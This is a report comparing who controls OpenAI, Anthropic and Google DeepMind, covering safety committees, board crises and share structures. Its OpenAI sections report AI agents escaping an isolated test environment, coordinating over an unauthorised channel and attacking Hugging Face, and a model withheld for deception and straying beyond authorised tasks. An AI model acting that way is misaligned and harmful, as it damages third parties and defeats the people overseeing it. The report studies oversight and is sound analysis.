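The boundary of "safety and security" also matters because outside it the directors return to the ordinary balancing duty. Under the memorandum, the term includes everything the foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, but OpenAI has not published a full definition. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Lobbying is another doubtful case, since a company might oppose a safety law to protect its profits.

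The committee has its own authority to oversee safety practices in the development and release of models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The contract and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers are both secret, so those powers could be broader or narrower than those in the public summary.

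OpenAI listed Altman as a member of this committee when Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined it in August 2024. Altman left the following month, when Kolter became chair. The chair must now be someone who is not on the company's board. Kolter can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This access reduces the risk that management will withhold from him something the board knows, but it does not help if the board has not heard about a problem.

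The committee depends on others for most of its information. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing dangerous abilities, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation can demand staff and resources from the company free of charge, and if the two disagree about what it needs, the foundation's judgment prevails. How much it has asked for is not public.

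Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen argue in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. OpenAI already has one that can halt releases, but it is unclear whether its members know enough in time to use that power.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business directly when its board dismissed Altman. The board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat.

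- Thursday, November 16. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had agreed to act. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive, and Sutskever arranged a video call with Altman for the next day.
- Friday, November 17. The directors dismissed Altman on the call at noon in San Francisco. Their public statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.
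- Saturday, November 18. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and negotiations began.
- Sunday, November 19. Altman came to OpenAI's office for talks. They failed, and the directors named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
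- Monday, November 20. Employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. It stated that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati was among them, and so was Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday, November 21. Late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

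Toner gave some of the board's reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board, completed that March, was less critical of Altman. It found that the old board had removed him because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

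Some of the participants testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*. In a pretrial deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever also testified that the process had been rushed, that the board was inexperienced, and that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis. In her own deposition, which became public in 2026, Murati alleged, as described earlier, that Altman had misled her about a safety review.

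This testimony strengthens the case that the directors had specific complaints in 2023, even though they did not explain them to the staff. It also makes the outcome more surprising, because two of the board's main sources on Altman's conduct signed the letter demanding his return. They may have believed the accusations but also thought the company would collapse without him.

In the terms used to record contested decisions, the staff and Microsoft overruled the board. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft offered them jobs, and that offer put pressure on the board because nearly all of them were prepared to accept it. The crisis also endangered a deal, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many employees expected to sell shares. The UK's competition regulator likewise saw Microsoft as one of several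 causes.

Altman made concessions. He agreed to the investigation, and neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat at first. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended. The effect on the board's membership lasted longer because OpenAI's directors choose their own successors. The three directors who emerged from that week's negotiations chose the next ones, and successive appointments led to the present board. Of the six directors of November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo remain.

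The 2025 agreements would not prevent a repeat of 2023, when the directors had to reverse their dismissal of the chief executive because employees were about to leave. The agreements protect the foundation's right to appoint directors, but they do not make employees stay. The board now has more members with experience of running large companies, who might prepare a dismissal better and explain it sooner, but no comparable dispute has tested them.

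### Who has delayed a model

Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, calls this encouraging.

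Sworn testimony from Kolter, the committee's chair, is strong evidence that the committee's review is more than a formality. The requests for data matter as much as the two formal delays, since they suggest that members examined what they received. But Kolter did not name the models or give reasons in the passages quoted. He had chaired the committee for more than a year before the restructuring, so the requests may predate the present agreements.

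The lack of resistance is also ambiguous. Management may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee's power, or because they were short and it was not ready to release anyway. Kolter's account does not describe the committee stopping a release that the chief executive badly wanted and could have carried out, which would be the strongest evidence of control.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation. His answer confirms that the foundation had no researchers of its own who could check the company's results. Not For Private Gain takes it as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the foundation's oversight role, but that inference may be too strong,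 because the question was about research staff.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, explained that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

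Jain explained the decision but did not say who made it. The committee could have ordered the delay, approved a recommendation from Jain's team, or heard about it after Altman had decided. The episode therefore shows that someone at OpenAI can put a safety standard ahead of a release date, but it is not evidence that the foundation can do so against management's wishes. The committee's entry should be "untested" until OpenAI discloses more.

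### The Hugging Face break-in

The committee's best-documented power is over releases, but OpenAI's most serious known safety failure involved unreleased models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined the attack.

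OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence largely from the company's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin to communicate on an internal message board |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
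| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The committee might have wanted to make at least two of the decisions in these events itself: whether to stop the evaluation in June and whether to restart testing in July. Both fall within its responsibility for safety in model development. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

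If the committee did not know, the staff had de facto control over the decisions because only they had the information, and the remedy is faster reporting. The power to halt a release could not have prevented the harm, which happened during testing. If the committee did know and agreed to continue, the problem was its judgment, and the remedy is more expertise or independence.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing much of the training and testing of its Astra models until the work could move to more secure systems, and it promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework should have set out the safeguards before the company needed them. The coalition could not establish what part, if any, the committee had played before the attack.

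Christiano joined the committee seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. His expertise could make the committee less dependent on management's account of a risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI therefore gave a committee seat to a public critic of its industry, but he is only one member, and he asks outsiders to judge the company by results they can verify.

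California has since treated the foundation as answerable for the company's conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, names both as defendants and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### OpenAI's account and the coalition's

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the company's structure as the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI can cite the foundation's right to appoint the whole board, the special rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain accepts that these provisions exist. It considers the 2025 outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business and the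 mission took priority in every decision.

The coalition's disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about how formal authority is used. In September 2026 it rated the company's compliance with the 20 commitments, finding five met and presuming another eight met, generally because it saw no public sign of a breach. It marked three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule for safety, the provision of staff and resources to the foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. It rated one partly met, one uncertain, and two not yet due.

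The many presumptions are a reason to be cautious about both accounts. Neither the coalition nor the public can see the committee's contract, minutes or requests for resources. The attorneys general can see more, because OpenAI must send California the contract and its leaders must meet regularly with the attorney general's office. The coalition is also an advocate with a settled view of the restructuring. Its inference from the Hugging Face attack is weaker than its reading of the documents. A serious security failure raises doubts about whether the directors put the mission first, but carelessness could have caused it without any thought of profit.

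The first annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission could resolve some of these questions. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, and October 28, 2026 marked one year since the restructuring. The coalition found no report in September, and whether OpenAI published one by the anniversary is unconfirmed. The foundation's tax filing, which the New York Times described in December, covers the charity's assets and grants rather than the company's safety decisions, so it is not a substitute for the report.

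### After a stock market listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's powers, which last as long as the foundation holds the Class N stock. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, since the foundation would choose all its directors. Even if the exchange then exempted OpenAI from some governance rules, its commitments to the attorneys general would still require a majority of independent directors and independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

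As of September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing unchanged. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm this in the annual report and to publish the foundation's written approval of any change that requires it. The prospectus will be better evidence of whether these terms survive than either side's assurances.

Selling new shares to the public would also dilute the foundation's ordinary stake. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, a 22.3% stake would fall to about 20%, and the foundation would need allies with more than 13% of the votes to protect a director from removal. Investors who dislike the Class N stock might pay more for shares if OpenAI eliminated it. The foundation's board would decide whether to give up the stock, and nine of its eleven directors also have a duty to the company that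 would receive the money.

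## Anthropic: the trust and the seven founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a mission body with up to five trustees, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has enough votes to elect the other three. The trust therefore formally controls the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. There is no public sign that the trust has ever used its majority against the founders, and the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help.

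The structure took effect when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes it based on the final prospectus. Zinner shares the byline with a bot, so the company's filings are safer evidence where they cover the same point. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last amendment before the listing, confirms the trust's board majority and the founders' share of the vote.

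### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
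| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

The founders vote through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its first members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Their Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so its votes grow with the number of Class A shares. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then doubles the Class A stock, Class F has about 20.08 billion. At Tern, by contrast, Holm lost the majority once the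 company had sold 1,200 new shares.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own 1.68 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. They could give away 98% of their stock and still direct the Class F vote, so the pledge does not weaken their control.

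Public investors have little say. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, but warned in its S-1 that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the underwriters' extra shares, so the owners of 28% of the company have no part in electing the three directors. Both firms still have leverage through their chip and finance contracts. If a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares, but the founders still have 50.1% of the vote.

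Unlike the founders' share, Class T gives the trust no general vote, only the right to elect and remove its own group of directors. Zinner notes that the charter requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic uses the resulting exemption from independence rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board committee that nominates directors.

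### What the listing changed

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, investors with voting preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this arrangement based on the charter then in force. Some earlier charters had given the investors' director more power by requiring either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a secret agreement.

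The founders therefore gained power mainly from investors. The trust kept its four seats, while the investors' separate seat became one of three that the founders can fill. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time.

### When the founders disagree or leave

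A majority of the founders in the LLC (four, while all seven remain) decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

Suppose three founders support one candidate for the board, three support another, and the seventh abstains. If the Class A shareholders split 60 to 40 for the first candidate, the Class F votes split the same way, and that candidate wins with 60% of the total. The public shareholders would then decide an election they could not otherwise affect. A deadlock cannot arise on a yes-or-no question if all seven founders vote, but it becomes more likely when one leaves, because six can divide evenly.

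The Class F share ends if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three remain, the share continues, and two of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Once Class F is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Companies once adopted such boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders. Slowing a takeover fits Anthropic's purpose, because the company has long worried about authoritarian or malicious actors gaining control of AI.

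Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. "Run" may be too strong, since the trust would choose directors, who would still choose the chief executive. But the founders' departure would remove the only group that can outvote all the other shareholders, while the trust would keep its right to four seats.

### If the trust's share ends

The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its end in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The MPower case suggests that such provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom.

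The founders' Class F stock carries a vote on every director outside the Class T group. If Class T disappeared while Class F remained, the founders would presumably be able to elect the whole board, including the trust's four seats. They therefore have the most to gain from ending the trust, which makes the rules for overriding it especially important.

### Who can override the trust

Outsiders raised this question long before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In the October 2026 post, loops found no such power in the charter. The charter let the Class T share become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that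 any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust's own agreement.

These two findings are compatible. A charter can protect the trust completely while a separate contract allows others to dissolve it.

Reports before the listing gave a threshold of 85% of the voting power, but they predate the Class F and Class E shares, so that figure is a poor guide to the new rules. If it still applied and the Class F votes counted towards it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes, including their own.

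After reading the S-1 that Anthropic filed on October 26, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing directly supports part of this reading, because it gives employees a class of stock with votes on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

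| Who acts | Can they override the trust? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shareholders without the founders | No, at least while a majority of the founders votes together | They have at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | No | They have no general vote |
| The founders alone | Apparently not | Their share does not elect or remove the trust's directors |
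| The founders and employees together | Yes, on Mowshowitz's reading | The October S-1, though the exact vote required is unconfirmed |
| The trustees, with other classes | They could agree to end Class T | The charter before the listing |

The remaining uncertainty is about the employees' vote. Requiring two thirds of the Class E stock would protect the trust better than requiring a bare majority. It also matters whether "overrule" means reversing one decision, removing the trust's directors or cancelling its share.

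The founders would find it difficult to amend the charter in the ordinary way, because that requires a board resolution, which the trust's four directors can vote down. A power to overrule the trust is therefore most useful to the founders if it doesn't require the board's approval.

Employees are a less independent check than outside shareholders would be, because the founders run the company and management decides whom to hire and dismiss. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, although they had no vote. Anthropic's employees can vote on some matters as well as resign. That vote can also protect the trust, since founders who wanted to weaken it would first have to persuade employees who may value the trust's independence.

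The founders' share of the vote also protects the trust from everyone except the founders. Investors who dislike a costly safety decision cannot win a general vote without the founders' support. Before the listing, outside investors and employees had more of the vote, and a large enough majority might have been able to act against the trust.

### The agreements outsiders cannot read

loops identified three agreements that were not public in early October:

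- The trust agreement, which governs the trustees and probably contains any power to dissolve the trust.
- The voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party. It might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way.
- The investors' rights agreement, which probably gave the investors' director some powers. It may have lost its importance, because preferred stock is not among the five classes that exist after the listing.

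On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published its S-1 with 33 exhibits. Their subjects include Dario Amodei's right to vote shares that belong to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the trust agreement or the voting agreement is among the exhibits.

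The company's summary of the trust in a securities filing is strong evidence, but a summary can omit conditions. For example, some large, long-standing stockholders reportedly have the right to enforce the trust agreement. That is different from a right to cancel it, and without the agreement's text it is hard to tell how far the right extends.

### The trustees and how they get their seats

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The notice gives her a chance to object before an appointment, but the prospectus, as Zinner describes it, gives the committee no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit.

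Four of the five places have occupants:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust. He heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and used to be a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. He joined in June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment on July 9.
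- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. He joined in October, days before the S-1, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. The doubt has weakened somewhat because only Shah remains from the first group. The founders' influence can still persist, since the trustees choose their own successors and people tend to choose those they agree with.

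The trustees own no Anthropic stock, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in its company and shares most of its directors with it. No trustee sits on Anthropic's board, so trustees can judge the directors' work without having taken part in it.

The trustees' distance from the company is also a disadvantage. Shah and Fontaine run other organisations, and none of the trustees works at Anthropic. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the founders are much more likely to be informed about a new model, so their proposals may prevail even when the trust has the right to intervene.

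Anthropic intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees clearly cover the last three. None has made a career in AI safety research, although Stubbs has the scientific training to question technical evidence. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees and served until April 2024. Mowshowitz considers the current trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His criticism concerns how the trustees might use their power, and would apply even if nobody could overrule them.

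### The empty seats

The trust has often been slow to fill vacancies. One of its first trustees left in December 2023 and Christiano left four months later. Outside observers complained that the trust had replaced neither. One of its five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

A vacancy on the company's board matters more. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026. On October 7 the board had these members:

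| Director | Elected by | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | President and chair of the board |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred stock | None listed |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | Co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Chief executive of Novartis, member of the safety and risk committee |
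| Chris Liddell | The trust | Former White House official, member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vacant | The trust | |

loops inferred by elimination that the trust had elected Liddell, since the announcement of the appointment did not mention who had made it. If that is right, the trust had four directors in place from April 14, when it appointed Narasimhan, until Kreps left on May 22. That is less than six weeks.

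Each side had elected three of the six directors. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split along those lines, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the outcome. For at least four and a half months, the trust had the right to a majority of the board but did not have one.

There is no evidence that the board divided in this way, and a director elected by the trust may agree with the founders on most things. The trustees may also have been searching carefully for a replacement before the listing. But their formal control could lapse without anyone else taking the seat from them.

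### How the trust could stop a release

The trust cannot directly forbid Anthropic to release a model. According to Popular AI, the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to act through the board if Amodei wanted to release a model they considered too dangerous.

1. The trustees must learn of the plan in time. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. It is unclear whether an ordinary release counts as a transfer, since customers usually use the model on servers that Anthropic or its partners run.
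2. They must persuade the directors. The trust elects them, but as directors of a public benefit corporation they have to make their own judgment and need not follow instructions.
3. If persuasion fails, the trustees can remove directors and elect others. This could take weeks if they have no candidates ready, and one seat may need someone else's approval.
4. Four directors can then order a delay or, if Amodei refuses, dismiss him.
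5. The founders could try to overrule the trust with the employees' votes, or the employees could threaten to leave.

The first and third steps depend on time. A trust that gets a month's notice of a release and has already chosen possible directors is much stronger than one that gets two days' notice.

According to the Wall Street Journal article, the trust can block important decisions. That may refer to this indirect route or to a power in the undisclosed agreements. The indirect route has better support because it follows from the S-1.

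It is also unclear who has the final word inside the company. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a powerful model. The board can intervene under ordinary company law without such a rule, but it may learn of a release decision only after management has made it. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could be the first to see a problem. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both owe their seats to the trust.

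### What the decisions so far reveal

The trust and the founders are not known to have disagreed on any decision, so the evidence about de facto control is indirect.

The founders' own share is the closest thing to a test. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve it. A charter amendment ordinarily needs the board's approval too, and the trust's directors, who held half of the filled seats that autumn, did not prevent the change. They may have welcomed it as protection from outside investors, or they may have been unwilling to oppose the founders shortly before the IPO. The new share did not take away any of the trust's seats, so the directors' consent does not show that they would accept a direct loss of power.

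A second case is the Mythos model, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 instead of the general public because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The trustees reportedly had a part in this decision. They had influence over the release if they advised Amodei and he agreed, but control only if he wanted a general release and they stopped it. The public evidence does not establish that he wanted a general release.

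Management had its own reasons for caution. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) presents it as an achievement that Claude models helped defenders find more than 33,000 serious flaws before attackers could exploit them. A general release might have given attackers the same ability to find flaws. The limited release is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will forgo some sales for safety, but it does little to show that the trust can make it do so.

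On November 30, ten days after the offering closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller experiments continued. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. He also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved.

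The delay went further than the S-1 had led some readers to expect. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, the company unilaterally postponed a training run.

Amodei announced and defended the delay, so he evidently supported it. His announcement does not establish whether he, the research staff, the board or the trust first proposed it. The board may have decided on the delay or only ratified it. In either case, because the chief executive favoured the delay, it cannot show whether the trust could impose a decision he opposed.

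It does suggest how the new share structure affects outside investors. They had just paid about $81 billion for their shares, and delaying the model could delay revenue. Even if most of them had objected, they could not have elected directors to reverse the decision while the founders stayed united. The founders would have the same protection if they wanted to speed up.

Spending is a less visible test of the trust's authority. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. No public evidence shows that the trust's directors contested these contracts. If a future board decided to stop selling new models for a year, Anthropic would still owe the payments due that year.

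Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands earlier in 2026 was a dispute between the company and a government, so it does not show how the trust and the founders would settle a dispute between themselves. The trust should be recorded as "untested" on dismissing the chief executive or halting a release against his wishes.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Giving them a permanent majority of the general vote prevents investors from using the three remaining seats, or a shareholder proposal, to push for faster profit. The trust is intended as a further check on how the company balances profit with its public purpose. Because the LLC acts by majority, no single founder has the power of someone who holds a majority of the votes alone.

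Investors often accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures help explain why investors bought Anthropic's shares, but they are not evidence that founders make safer decisions. The higher returns may simply reflect that successful founders are better able to demand extra votes.

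A right to override the trust can also be defended, because trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims, and shareholders could not vote them out. The law professor Jesse Fried made this kind of objection in Fortune (2026) to the independent board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. If Anthropic's employees must agree before the founders can act, the override might correct a serious failure by the trustees without leaving the decision to the founders alone.

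Critics argue that the trust's authority depends on the people it is supposed to check. The founders run the company, know more about its models than the trustees do, can elect three directors, and helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish as long as they hold the Class F share. The trust could prevail only if it acted quickly, its directors continued to support it, and the employees refused to help the founders overrule it.

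This is a strong account of who runs Anthropic today, but it does not prove that the trust is powerless. The founders need employees' support to override the trust, and they could lose the confidence of staff, customers and regulators if they campaigned publicly to weaken it. Amodei may also be avoiding proposals that the trust's directors would reject.

The trustees can also make a disagreement public. Anthropic's benefit report, which it plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. A trustee who objected to a release could use the commentary to tell shareholders and employees, although a yearly report would usually appear too late to stop the release.

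## Google DeepMind: a laboratory under a parent company

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, with no shareholders or board of its own. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have enough votes to choose the board. This chain includes no body charged with protecting the lab's mission, although DeepMind's founders spent years trying to obtain one.

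### From the founders' votes to the laboratory

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. Page and Brin own 89% of the Class B stock. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports what percentage of the vote they held as of April 6, 2026.

| Level | Who is there | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
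| Shareholders | Page (27.4% of the votes), Brin (25.3%), everyone else (47.3%) | Nobody |
| Alphabet's board | Ten directors, including Page, Brin and Pichai | The shareholders, at the annual election or by removing a director at any time |
| Chief executive | Pichai | The board |
| Head of Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu | Pichai |

Neither founder has a majority alone, so the other shareholders can decide a vote if the two disagree. Nobody can outvote them while they agree. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so together they can also block any candidate. In June 2026, a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote failed with about 31% support. If Page and Brin opposed it, most of the other votes were in favour.

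Seven of the ten directors are independent under Nasdaq's rules, including the chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. They still need the founders' votes to keep their seats, and two of them, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, have been directors since the 1990s.

The board met eight times in 2025. None of its five standing committees is devoted to AI safety. The closest is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It met once that year. Page, Brin and Pichai make up the Executive Committee, which can act on certain strategic matters. That committee did not meet in 2025, so the three made any joint decisions about AI that year outside it.

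These directors also oversee Search, YouTube, a cloud business and self-driving cars, and are unlikely to know enough to choose between two plans for training a model. Pichai knows more, but he has the same businesses to run. The head of the laboratory therefore has a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over technical choices, for as long as Pichai keeps him in the job.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

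Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that grew out of the sale, included Musk and met only once.

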